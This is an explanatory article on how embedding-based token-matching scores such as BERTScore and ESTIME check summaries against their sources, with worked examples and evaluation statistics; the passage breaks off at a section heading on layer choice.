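# Scoring factual consistency by matching output tokens to source tokens in embedding space, and how the score depends on shared words

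## What does it mean to check an output against its source token by token?

A token-matching consistency score estimates whether a source text supports an output, which is usually a summary written by a language model. Such summaries read fluently but may attach the wrong name to an event or add a date that isn't in the article, and checking each one by hand against a long article is slow. To automate the check, a program takes each token (a word or word piece) of the output, finds the most similar token in the source using vectors from a pretrained language model, and then evaluates the pair. Examples include BERTScore (when used to compare the output with the source), ESTIME and ESTIME-soft.

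### Support, truth and resemblance to a model answer

An output is factually consistent if the source supports every claim in it. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) apply this definition strictly in *TRUE*, a comparison of twelve consistency metrics on eleven datasets. They count a claim without support in the source as inconsistent even if it is true. They reason that judging truth about the world depends on the judge's knowledge and values, which makes the task poorly defined. They also set aside opinions and chit-chat, which are not factual claims.

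An invented example will serve for all the scores:

- Source: "The mayor of Leeds opened the bridge on Monday. The mayor of York closed the market on Friday."
- Output A: "The mayor of York opened the bridge on Monday."
- Output B: "The mayor of Derby opened the bridge on Monday."
- Output C: "The mayor of Leeds inaugurated the bridge on Monday."

Output A is inconsistent with the source, although all nine of its words occur there. Outputs B and C each share eight of their nine words with the source. B, which adds "Derby", is inconsistent, while C is consistent because to inaugurate a bridge is to open it. If the newspaper had mixed up the mayors and the mayor of York really did open the bridge, Output A would be true but still inconsistent with the source.

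*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case of this kind. A BBC article about the race for London mayor did not mention the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and one system's summary both correctly gave it as 2016. Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic errors, which misuse material from the source as Output A does, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere as Output B does. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source count as neither, so Output C passes. Maynez and colleagues are more lenient about true additions than Honovich and colleagues, and accept them when they improve the summary. This difference mattered little in their data, because over 90% of the extrinsic additions were false.

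The difference can be much larger in other settings. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria out formally. Let $R$ be the text that should supply the support, $R \models c$ mean that $R$ supports claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ mean that $R$ contradicts it. An output fails on support if

$$\exists c:\; R \not\models c,$$

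and it fails on correctness if

$$\exists c:\; R \models \neg c \;\text{ or }\; (c \text{ is a specific factual claim and } c \text{ is false}).$$

A true addition that the reference $R$ doesn't support fails a test of support but passes a test of correctness. In one study, $R$ was a short answer from a question-answering dataset, but the same logic applies when $R$ is a source article. People labeled 900 model answers for correctness, and language models then judged the same answers. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers and missed 4 incorrect ones when the instruction was worded in terms of support, compared with 76 wrongly flagged and 47 missed when it was worded in terms of correctness. The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning widened from content without support in the input to content that is wrong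 about the world. "Factual consistency" is the safer term for whether the source supports the output.

A third property, resemblance to a reference, is easy to confuse with both. Many older metrics compare the output with a reference, which is a model answer written by a person. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed *BERTScore* for this comparison, mainly in machine translation, and others later replaced the reference with the source. The reference and the source are not interchangeable. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the journalists' own summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that 76.9% contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported by the article. An output could match such a reference perfectly and contain the same unsupported content.

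### From words to vectors

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the model behind most of these scores, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "scroll" and "##ing". An output word that is absent from the source may therefore still share a piece with a source word.

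The model represents each token by an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The textbook chapter *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) begins with a toy version in which the numbers count how often "a", "computer" and "pie" appear near a given word in a few snippets of text. "Cherry" is (1, 0, 1), "strawberry" is (0, 0, 2) and "information" is (1, 1, 0). Real models learn their numbers during training and have hundreds per token, but words that occur in similar contexts still tend to get similar vectors. Similar words are not always synonyms, which can replace each other without changing whether a sentence is true. "Cat" and "dog" are only similar, and so, presumably, are "Leeds" and "York".

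Two measures of similarity between vectors recur in these scores. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

$$u \cdot v = \sum_k u_k v_k, \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The dot product is 2 for "cherry" and "strawberry" and 1 for "cherry" and "information". Singh (2024) notes in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of lecture slides, that the dot product is biased by vector length. If the numbers for "strawberry" were twice as large, its dot product with "cherry" would double to 4, but their cosine would stay at about 0.71 because it depends only on the vectors' directions. The cosine for "cherry" and "information" is 0.5. Cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

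A token's raw embedding is the vector it has before the model takes any context into account. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as stored in a learned lookup table, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The word "mayor" occurs twice in the example source and has the same raw embedding both times.

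The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer updates the vector at every position with information from the other positions. The resulting vectors are called contextual embeddings. The two occurrences of "mayor" now have different embeddings because one appears near Leeds and a bridge and the other near York and a market. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this effect in BERT and two other models. Vectors of the same word in different contexts were less similar in the upper layers than in the lower ones, and on average a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variation among them. Every layer produces its own contextual embeddings, so anyone building a score has to choose which layer to use.

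Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, warn that the final-layer contextual embeddings of any two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1, because all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. A cosine of 0.8 might therefore indicate a close match in one layer but mean very little in another.

A contextual embedding also retains information about the token itself. Rizwan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover each token from its vector, and found this easiest in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle of the model, and somewhat easier again after that. Hiding the token removes its own contribution. BERT is well suited to this because it was trained to predict hidden tokens. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and had the model predict the originals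 from the text on both sides. A masked embedding is the vector the model computes at a position where the mask symbol replaces the token, so it reflects only the context. If "York" is hidden in Output A and "Derby" in Output B, the two outputs become the same text, so their masked embeddings at that position are identical (provided each name is a single token). Their ordinary contextual embeddings there would differ.

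### Find the match, then judge the pair

Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th output token and $e'_\alpha$ for the embedding at position $\alpha$ in the source. The best match of output token $i$ is the source position

$$\beta(i) = \arg\max_{\alpha}\ \mathrm{sim}(e_i, e'_\alpha),$$

where sim is the dot product or the cosine. The program does this for each output token separately, so several output tokens may share a best match, and many source positions will be nobody's match. That is as it should be. A summary that leaves out York's market altogether has omitted something, but it has not introduced anything unsupported.

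Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity*, compare the procedure to what a careful human reader does. At each point in a summary, the reader recalls the place in the text with a similar context and checks that the summary fills that context in the same way. A "fact" is then a context together with the token that fills it. They rightly call this representation simplistic. For example, the fact that the mayor of Leeds opened the bridge involves a person, an act and an object, but the program never combines the three into one claim. Any information it uses about how they relate must come from the embeddings.

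The scores differ in how they evaluate the pair formed by an output token and its best match in the source. A similarity-only score uses only the similarity of each pair, which it averages over the output or compares with a threshold. BERTScore is an averaging score of this kind when it compares the output with the source instead of a reference. An identity-based score checks whether the two tokens are the same. *ESTIME* (Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2021) uses this check and counts every mismatch as an alarm. A graded score, such as ESTIME-soft, replaces the check with the similarity of the two tokens' raw embeddings.

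None of the three needs examples of consistent and inconsistent outputs to learn from, unlike their main alternative, the entailment model. Researchers train an entailment model on pairs of texts labeled "entails", "contradicts" or "neutral", and it classifies each new pair as a whole. For factual consistency, both "contradicts" and "neutral" count as failures, since a source that is neutral about a claim does not support it.

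### How researchers test such a score

Researchers usually test a consistency score by comparing it with human ratings. Vasilyev and Bohannon tested ESTIME on SummEval, a dataset of 100 news articles, each summarized by 16 systems. Three experts rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency and three other qualities. Since the score and the ratings are in different units, researchers compare the rankings they produce.

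Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to ranks instead of raw values. Kendall's $\tau$ goes through all pairs of summaries. A pair is concordant if the score and the humans put its two members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs out of $n_t$,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_t}.$$

Suppose the humans rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and the score ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, which gives $\tau \approx 0.67$, while $\rho$ is 0.8. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, but a $\tau$ should only be set beside another $\tau$. (A score that counts errors ought to correlate negatively with quality, so authors usually flip its sign.)

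Ties in the expert ratings limit how high $\tau$ can be on SummEval. Honovich and colleagues found that all three experts gave the top consistency rating to 81.6% of the summaries, so in about two thirds of all pairs the experts rated both summaries equally. Vasilyev and Bohannon use Tau-c, a variant that allows for ties, but a tied pair still adds nothing to the numerator, and even a score that ordered all the remaining pairs correctly would have a Tau-c far below 1. Small values of $\tau$ on this dataset are therefore weaker evidence against a score than they appear.

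Honovich and colleagues prefer a different statistic, ROC AUC, which needs only a yes-or-no label for each output. To use a score as a detector, one flags every output that scores below a chosen threshold. Each threshold gives a true positive rate (the share of inconsistent outputs that are flagged) and a false positive rate (the share of consistent outputs that are flagged). The ROC curve plots the first against the second over all thresholds, and the AUC is the area under the curve. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen consistent output scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, with ties counting as half. For the three example outputs, the AUC would be 1 if C scored above both A and B, 0.5 if it scored above only one of them, and 0 if it scored below both. Chance level is 0.5, and some authors multiply AUC values by 100. Even when the AUC is good, the user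 still has to find a threshold that works.

A metric can correlate weakly with consistency ratings for single summaries but strongly with ratings for whole systems. At the summary level, Vasilyev and Bohannon correlate 1,600 scores with 1,600 ratings. At the system level, they first average over the 100 articles, which leaves only 16 pairs of numbers. One version of SummaQA, a measure based on question answering, reached a $\rho$ of 0.20 with the consistency ratings at the summary level and 0.91 at the system level, the highest system-level figure in their comparison. Vasilyev and Bohannon suspect that some measures respond to a system's general style, which may be related to how many errors it makes on average, and hardly at all to the particular error in a particular summary. Averaging would hide that weakness. The system-level figure is relevant to choosing between two summarization systems,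 though it is based on only 16 points. The summary-level correlation or the AUC is more useful for judging whether a particular summary is wrong.

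## How is a score computed from embedding similarity alone?

Zhang and colleagues developed BERTScore, which uses only embedding similarity, because metrics that count shared words handle paraphrases badly. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU, the standard word-overlap metric in machine translation, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter has the right meaning. Embeddings can match "imported" with "foreign".

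### The computation

The program runs the output and the reference through the same language model, one at a time, and keeps the contextual embeddings from one layer. It masks nothing. It scales every vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine, and then computes the cosine of every output token with every reference token. Let $e_1,\dots,e_m$ be the output embeddings and $e'_1,\dots,e'_n$ those of the reference. The cosines form a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Precision is the average of the largest entry in each row, recall is the average of the largest entry in each column, and F1 combines the two:

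$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\alpha}\, e_i\cdot e'_\alpha, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\max_{i}\, e_i\cdot e'_\alpha, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision is high if everything in the output resembles something in the reference, and recall is high if everything in the reference resembles something in the output. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation, where it was more reliable than precision or recall. The choice can matter a great deal in other tasks, such as image captioning. Across the twelve captioning systems they compared, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with human judgements, while precision had a correlation of −0.105.

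The user also has to choose a model and a layer. Zhang and colleagues tuned the layer on human ratings of translations and found that intermediate layers generally worked best. For their recommended English model, the large version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), they chose layer 17 of 24. *FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020), a framework for evaluating summaries, repeated the search with 19 models because a layer that suits translation may not suit summaries. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark of unfaithful summaries, and *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) both use a newer model, a version of DeBERTa trained on entailment data. BERTScore still needs no labeled examples in that setup, but the model that produces its embeddings was trained on them.

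### Greedy and optimal matching

BERTScore matches tokens greedily, choosing each token's counterpart independently. The main alternative is optimal matching, as in MoverScore, which appeared shortly after BERTScore. It gives each token a weight and looks for the way to move all the weight from one text's tokens to the other's that minimizes the total distance in embedding space, multiplying each distance by the amount of weight moved.

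Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from optimal matching over greedy matching on translations into English from seven languages, using the same BERT model for both. Without MoverScore's other refinements, such as combining several layers, greedy F1 correlated better with human ratings for six of the languages (for German, 0.680 against 0.661 for the better of two MoverScore variants) and was practically tied for Turkish. When both methods used those refinements, greedy matching was ahead for four languages and behind for three, mostly by tiny margins.

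That comparison used pairs of sentences with roughly the same content. Greedy matching is also better suited to checking a short summary against a long article, because an optimal plan has to match the whole article to the summary, so every omitted passage would lower the summary's score. MoverScore also gives the same result in both directions, so it does not provide separate precision and recall, which is partly why Koto and colleagues rejected it. The drawback of greedy matching is that it matches each token separately, so one half of an output sentence can match one part of the source while the other half matches a quite different part.

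### Weighting and rescaling

In the plain average, "the" counts as much as "York". BERTScore therefore offers an optional weight, the inverse document frequency (idf), which is larger for rarer tokens. Given $M$ reference sentences $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)}$, the weight of token $w$ is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\left[w\in x^{(k)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the sentence contains $w$ and 0 otherwise. A token that occurs in every sentence gets weight 0, and one that occurs in a single sentence out of 1,000 gets about 6.9. (A smoothing term takes care of tokens that occur in none.) Writing $t_i$ for the $i$-th output token, the weighted precision is

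$$P_{\mathrm{idf}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(t_i)\,\max_\alpha e_i\cdot e'_\alpha}{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(t_i)}.$$

Weighting raised the correlation of recall on image captions from 0.888 to 0.917. On translations it helped a little or not at all, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their remaining experiments.

Rescaling deals with a different problem: because even unrelated words can have high cosines, raw scores crowd together near the top of the scale. The release notes in PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the authors' own software package, concede that good and bad examples get very similar numbers with RoBERTa. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, until they had a million pairs. The average score of these pairs is the baseline $b$, and the rescaled precision is

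$$\hat{P} = \frac{P-b}{1-b}.$$

In a worked example in CERN's *bert-score 0.3.13*, a copy of the package's documentation, rescaling changes a raw precision of 0.957 to 0.747. These figures imply a baseline of about 0.83, which is roughly what two unrelated English sentences score with the recommended model. Rescaling only makes the scores easier to read. It is linear, so it doesn't change any ranking or correlation with human ratings.

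Raw BERTScore values are easy to misread. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), a paper on checking summaries by question answering, gives an example of an unsupported summary sentence that BERTScore failed to catch. The source sentence calls the black poplar one of the rarest native trees in the UK, while the summary is about Northern Irish trees on a list drawn up by a Welsh architecture trust. The summary scored 83.06%, which Durmus and colleagues attribute to overlapping concepts. If they used the large RoBERTa model, though, the summary would have scored about 83% against a random line from the web, and it would be a mistake to read the score as high.

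### Putting the source in the reference's place

BERTScore's formulas work for any two texts, so checking an output against its source only requires passing in the source in place of the reference. Koto and colleagues argue that this is the right comparison for consistency, since a summary may contain details that the source supports but the reference lacks.

Precision measures whether each output token has a similar counterpart in the source, which is close to measuring whether the source supports the output. Recall measures how much of the source the output covers, but a good summary leaves most of its source out. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) accordingly uses precision, under the name BERTScore_Art. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) also reports only precision,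 because it agreed best with human judgement on that paper's medical data. But in *HaRiM+*, Son, Park and colleagues (2022) found that recall did somewhat better than precision on one set of news summaries, though much worse on SummEval.

Much of the later use goes back to *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a benchmark of summaries with human-labeled errors, which computed BERTScore between summary and article. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, call the precision version BS-Fact. They used it to evaluate summaries and also to steer the model that writes them. At each step, their program takes the five most probable next tokens, completes the summary from each, scores the completed drafts with BS-Fact, and adds the weighted result to the token's log-probability. They picked BS-Fact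 for this job because it agrees well with human judgement and is quick to compute. (On one consumer graphics card, Zhang and colleagues processed 192.5 sentence pairs per second.)

*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) also evaluates with BS-Fact and compares its own method with one that uses BS-Fact to steer summaries. On one news dataset, the summaries steered by BS-Fact scored higher on BS-Fact (0.933 to 0.926) but lower on AlignScore, a trained consistency checker (0.816 to 0.865). A method that optimizes a score will naturally do well on it, so a high BS-Fact score is weak evidence that summaries steered by BS-Fact are consistent with their sources.

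Raw scores also stay within a narrow band when a summary is compared with its source instead of a reference. When Wan and colleagues switched from a partly random way of choosing words to a systematic search for probable sentences, BS-Fact on one news dataset rose from 91.8 to 94.2. The score from FactCC, an entailment model, rose from 54.1 to 84.2 on the same summaries.

Some 2026 papers on summarization compute BERTScore only against reference summaries and use other tools to check consistency. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026), on plain-language summaries of biomedical papers, counts BERTScore as a measure of relevance, and *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) lists it under generation quality. However, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) notes that using the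 source as the reference could narrow the gap between similarity metrics and other methods.

### Long sources

Sources, unlike references, are often too long for the language model to process at once. According to the package notes on PyPI, BERTScore cuts off any input after 510 tokens when it runs on BERT or RoBERTa. If a summary sentence correctly reports the end of a long article, its tokens can then be matched only to tokens from the beginning.

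Comparing sentence by sentence avoids the cut. Durmus and colleagues scored each summary sentence against every source sentence separately. They tried both the average and the maximum of the results, and the maximum worked better. This is unsurprising, since most sentences of an article have nothing to do with any given sentence of its summary. The maximum does require a single source sentence to supply matches for the whole summary sentence, which puts summaries that correctly merge two source sentences at a disadvantage. Koto and colleagues therefore average over the $n$ best source sentences. For a summary $Y$ and source $X$,

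$$\mathrm{score}(Y, X) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\in \mathrm{top}_n(t)} F(t,s),$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of summary sentences, $F(t,s)$ is the F1 score of summary sentence $t$ and source sentence $s$, and $\mathrm{top}_n(t)$ contains the $n$ sentences of $X$ with the highest F1. They found $n=3$ best for BERTScore. The price is that a summary sentence copied word for word from the article scores below 1 unless the article repeats it, because the second and third best sentences pull the average down.

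### Scoring Output A

Output A is "The mayor of York opened the bridge on Monday". In the source, the mayor of Leeds opened the bridge and the mayor of York closed the market. The similarities below are invented for illustration. The example treats each word as one token and ignores punctuation.

| Output word | Best match in the source | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The | The (second sentence) | 0.98 |
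| mayor | mayor (second sentence) | 0.95 |
| of | of (second sentence) | 0.96 |
| York | York (second sentence) | 0.90 |
| opened | opened (first sentence) | 0.96 |
| the | the (first sentence) | 0.98 |
| bridge | bridge (first sentence) | 0.97 |
| on | on (first sentence) | 0.98 |
| Monday | Monday (first sentence) | 0.97 |

The similarities add up to 8.65, so precision is 8.65/9 ≈ 0.96. A verbatim copy of the first source sentence would score closer to 1, but it would also outscore most accurate paraphrases, so 0.96 gives the user little reason to suspect an error. The program has matched "The mayor of York" with one event and "opened the bridge on Monday" with another, and the average doesn't show that the output combined the two.

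Weighting words by rarity helps less than one might hope. If "the", "of" and "on" get weight 0 and the other five words get equal weights, the score falls only to 0.95, because "York" itself has a good match. Comparing the output with one source sentence at a time does prevent "York" from matching the second sentence while the other words match the first. Suppose "York" then matches "Leeds" at 0.85, and the matches for "mayor" and "of" drop by 0.01 each. The score against the first sentence is 8.58/9 ≈ 0.95, so even a match with the wrong city lowers the score very little. Zhang and colleagues report similar real cases from translation. In one, the system wrote "English" where the reference had "German". Human raters ranked this translation 558th of 560 for similarity to its reference, while BERTScore ranked it 131st.

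With a real model, "York" might match either "York" or "Leeds" when both are available. The context in Output A, a mayor opening a bridge on Monday, favors "Leeds", while the word itself favors "York", so the match depends on how much information about the context and the word the chosen layer retains. BERTScore never tests whether two tokens are the same, but an unmasked embedding carries the token's identity along with its context, so a shared word can raise the similarity even where the contexts disagree. Son and colleagues found a correlation above 0.6 between a summary's BERTScore against the article and a measure of how many of the summary's word sequences are new.

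The same holds for similarity-only scores that use a threshold instead of an average. Liu and colleagues flag a token during generation if its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) to every source token exceeds a limit, set at 0.5 for one model and 0.9 for another. In a sample of annotated summaries, the first token of an unsupported passage was on average farther from the source than the tokens around it. But their formula computes each embedding from the token alone. Read literally, it gives any token that occurs in the source a distance of 0, so the method could never flag "York" in Output A.

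## How does a score that checks token identity work?

ESTIME (Estimator of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings) avoids BERTScore's problem with Output A. It matches tokens by their surrounding text alone and only then compares the words themselves. The score is the number of mismatches, or alarms, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

### Four assumptions

Vasilyev and Bohannon start from four assumptions:

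1. Every position in a summary has a context that loosely corresponds to the context of one or more positions in the source.
2. In the most similar context, the summary would normally use the same word as the source.
3. Summarization models add very few new words to a summary, meaning words that don't occur in the source.
4. The embeddings of a language model depend strongly on context.

The first assumption fits a summary that retells the article piece by piece. It fits less well when a sentence draws a conclusion from several paragraphs, since no single place in the source corresponds to it. ESTIME has no minimum similarity, so it still matches every word of such a sentence to the most similar source word and checks whether the two are the same.

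The second assumption is the riskiest. An early version of the paper, *Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings* (2021), argues that the context should suggest about the same embedding even if the summary is worded somewhat differently. This argument covers rewording around the hidden word, but not a change of the hidden word itself. Suppose the example source had a third sentence, "The mayor of Derby was inaugurated in May." The word "inaugurated" would then occur in the source, so ESTIME would check it in Output C ("The mayor of Leeds inaugurated the bridge on Monday"). The most similar context in the source contains "opened", so ESTIME would raise an alarm even though the output sentence is accurate.

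The third assumption is about the summarizers of 2021. Vasilyev and Bohannon observe that even systems designed to paraphrase often copied long spans of the source, while people vary their wording more. Vasilyev and Bohannon rely on this observation when they leave new words out of the count.

For the fourth assumption they cite Ethayarajh, whose measurements only partly support it. A word's embeddings vary a great deal with context, but two occurrences of the same word still had a higher cosine similarity than two different words. A score meant to match contexts therefore has to account for word identity.

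### Why the program hides the token

A token's contextual embedding can retain enough information to identify the token. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) passed 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset through the smaller version of BERT. They trained a linear map from the contextual embeddings back to the vectors that enter the model, then looked for the nearest input token in the same example. From the last layer, this recovered the right token 93% of the time, even though a separate, gradient-based measure showed that a token's own input typically made up only about 11% of the contributions to its last-layer embedding.

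The 93% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it depends on the trained map. When Brunner and colleagues compared the vectors directly, recovery was good up to layer 4 and then declined steadily. Even so, the word's identity would have some influence on the matching, so a same-token test would partly confirm information the matching had already used.

Masking stops this. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), a study of how predictions form from layer to layer, notes that the input at every masked position is the same mask symbol. Two masked embeddings can therefore differ only because of their context or the position numbers that BERT adds to its input.

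Yamada, Sasano and Takeda (2021), in *Semantic Frame Induction using Masked Word Embeddings and Two-Step Clustering*, also masked words, but to group verbs by the kind of situation they describe. For example, "get" belongs with "acquire" in "get more money" but not in "get worse". In a plot of ordinary BERT embeddings, uses of the two verbs differed more by verb than by situation. Once the verbs were masked, uses that describe the same situation lay close together, regardless of the original verb.

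Yamada and colleagues also tried mixtures of the two kinds of vector,

$$v = (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{word}} + \alpha\, v_{\text{mask}},$$

and tuned $\alpha$ on a separate set of verbs. Their best method used $\alpha = 0.7$, so the masked vector had more weight but the visible word still helped. (In a simpler method that clustered all the verbs in one step, the tuned value was 0, and masking brought no benefit.) The context alone evidently misses some of the meaning. ESTIME can afford to discard the word during matching because the next step compares the words directly.

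### The algorithm and its formula

The program works as follows:

1. Mask each source token, run BERT on the text around it, and keep the vector at the masked position from one chosen layer.
2. Do the same for the output, but only for tokens that occur at least once in the source.
3. For each of these output tokens, compute the dot product of its vector with every source vector. The source position with the largest dot product is the best match.
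4. If the token at that position differs from the output token, add one to the count.

To write this as a formula, let $t_i$ be the output tokens and $t'_\alpha$ the source tokens, with masked embeddings $e_i$ and $e'_\alpha$, and let $T$ be the source. For each output token, the source positions fall into two groups, those that hold the same token and those that hold a different one. The best dot product among the positions with the same token is

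$$s(i) = \max_{\alpha:\; t'_\alpha = t_i} e_i\cdot e'_\alpha .$$

The published score compares this with the best dot product among the positions with a different token:

$$N_a = \sum_{i:\; t_i \in T} H\!\left(\max_{\gamma:\; t'_\gamma \neq t_i} e_i\cdot e'_\gamma \;-\; s(i)\right),$$

where $H$ is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. In their follow-up, *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity*, Vasilyev and Bohannon write the score more simply. With $\beta(i)$ for the best match, as before,

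$$N_a = \sum_{i:\; t_i \in T} \left(1 - \delta_{t_i,\,t'_{\beta(i)}}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

The formulas agree because the best match overall must also be the best match in one of the two groups. If a position with a different token has the largest dot product, the argument of $H$ is positive and the published formula adds 1. In the simpler formula, $\delta$ is 0, so it also adds 1. If a position with the same token has the largest dot product, both formulas add 0. They can disagree only when the two groups tie exactly. The published formula then depends on the value chosen for $H(0)$, and the simpler one depends on which of the tied positions the program picks. Exact ties should be very rare, since the dot products are computed from vectors of a thousand decimal numbers.

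Both versions sum only over output tokens that occur in the source. The published formula needs this restriction because $s(i)$ would be a maximum over no positions for a new token, one that is absent from the source. The simpler formula would still give a result without it, but every new token would raise an alarm. ESTIME never tests new tokens, although they remain visible as context when the program hides the tokens around them. The restriction applies to tokens, not whole words, so if the tokenizer splits a new word into pieces, the program tests any piece that occurs in the source.

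Neither formula divides by the length of the output, so a 20-token summary with two alarms scores better than an 80-token summary with three, despite having more than twice the rate of alarms. The number of errors may matter more than their density, since a single unsupported claim makes an output inconsistent however long it is. But false alarms also add up with length, so a long accurate summary can score worse than a short one that contains a real error. This makes it hard to choose one threshold for summaries of very different lengths.

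### Scoring Output A again

ESTIME checks every word of Output A ("The mayor of York opened the bridge on Monday") because they all appear in the source. The dot products below are invented for illustration. They can exceed 1 because ESTIME doesn't scale its vectors to unit length. As before, each word counts as one token, and the example ignores punctuation and capital letters.

| Hidden output word | Best source position with the same word | Best source position with a different word | Alarm |
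|---|---|---|---|
| The | The: 92 | mayor: 45 | no |
| mayor | mayor: 94 | bridge: 51 | no |
| of | of: 96 | on: 54 | no |
| York | York: 81 | Leeds: 95 | yes |
| opened | opened: 90 | closed: 84 | no |
| the | the: 95 | on: 47 | no |
| bridge | bridge: 91 | market: 83 | no |
| on | on: 97 | of: 52 | no |
| Monday | Monday: 89 | Friday: 85 | no |

Hiding "York" in the output leaves "The mayor of", a gap, and "opened the bridge on Monday". Hiding "Leeds" in the first sentence of the source leaves exactly the same text. The sentence about York's market has only "The mayor of" and a few small words in common with it. The Leeds position therefore has the larger dot product, and because the two words differ, the score is 1. BERTScore did not clearly indicate this error.

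The rows for "opened", "bridge" and "Monday" are closer than the others because the wrong name remains visible when the program hides each of these words. When it hides "opened", for example, the name makes the context resemble the sentence in which the mayor of York closed a market. If a real model placed "closed" slightly ahead, ESTIME would raise a second alarm, on a correct word. The number of alarms can therefore differ from the number of errors, and an alarm doesn't reliably mark the wrong word. Vasilyev and Bohannon don't claim that it does, since they aim to produce a score, not to locate or correct errors. Still, each alarm comes with a source position, which shows a person checking the summary where to look.

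ESTIME skips "Derby" in Output B and "inaugurated" in Output C because neither word occurs in the source, so it would probably miss the error in B.

### Practical settings

Vasilyev and Bohannon use the BERT model *bert-large-uncased-whole-word-masking*. "Uncased" means that the tokenizer ignores capital letters, so "The" and "the" are the same token. "Whole-word masking" means that training hid all the pieces of a chosen word together. ESTIME itself masks single tokens, so when it hides one piece of a split word, the other pieces remain visible and may reveal the hidden one. Vasilyev and Bohannon found no crucial difference between this model and other versions of BERT, ALBERT or RoBERTa, but this one performed best overall. The method requires no training, and they note that a multilingual BERT would extend it to other languages.

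Masking takes a lot of computation, because in principle the model has to run once for every token. Vasilyev and Bohannon instead mask every eighth token in a single run, so eight runs, each with the masks shifted by one position, cover a whole stretch of text. Each masked token's context is then missing about one token in eight, but they consider the effect negligible at this spacing. BERT should also work well with this many gaps, because its training masked a similar share of tokens.

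Because BERT's input length is limited, ESTIME moves a window of 450 tokens along a long text. A token at the edge of a window would have context on only one side, so ESTIME doesn't mask any token within 50 tokens of an edge, unless that edge is the beginning or end of the text. An article of 800 tokens needs two windows, which overlap by 100 tokens. The first supplies vectors for tokens 1 to 400 and the second for tokens 401 to 800. With eight runs per window, ESTIME needs 16 runs instead of 800. Unlike BERTScore, which cuts off a long input, ESTIME can match a summary sentence with the end of a long article.

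The margin of 50 tokens is probably larger than necessary. Brunner and colleagues found that a token's closest neighbors contributed most to its embedding at every depth they examined, although more distant tokens contributed more in the later layers than in the earlier ones. They studied visible tokens in short texts, so their result may not apply exactly here.

To test the shortcuts, Vasilyev and Bohannon doubled both distances, to 16 tokens between masks and margins of 100. The correlations with human ratings hardly changed. (The captions of their plots give the distance between masks as 8 for both settings. If the captions are right, the comparison tested only the wider margins.)

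### Which layer to use

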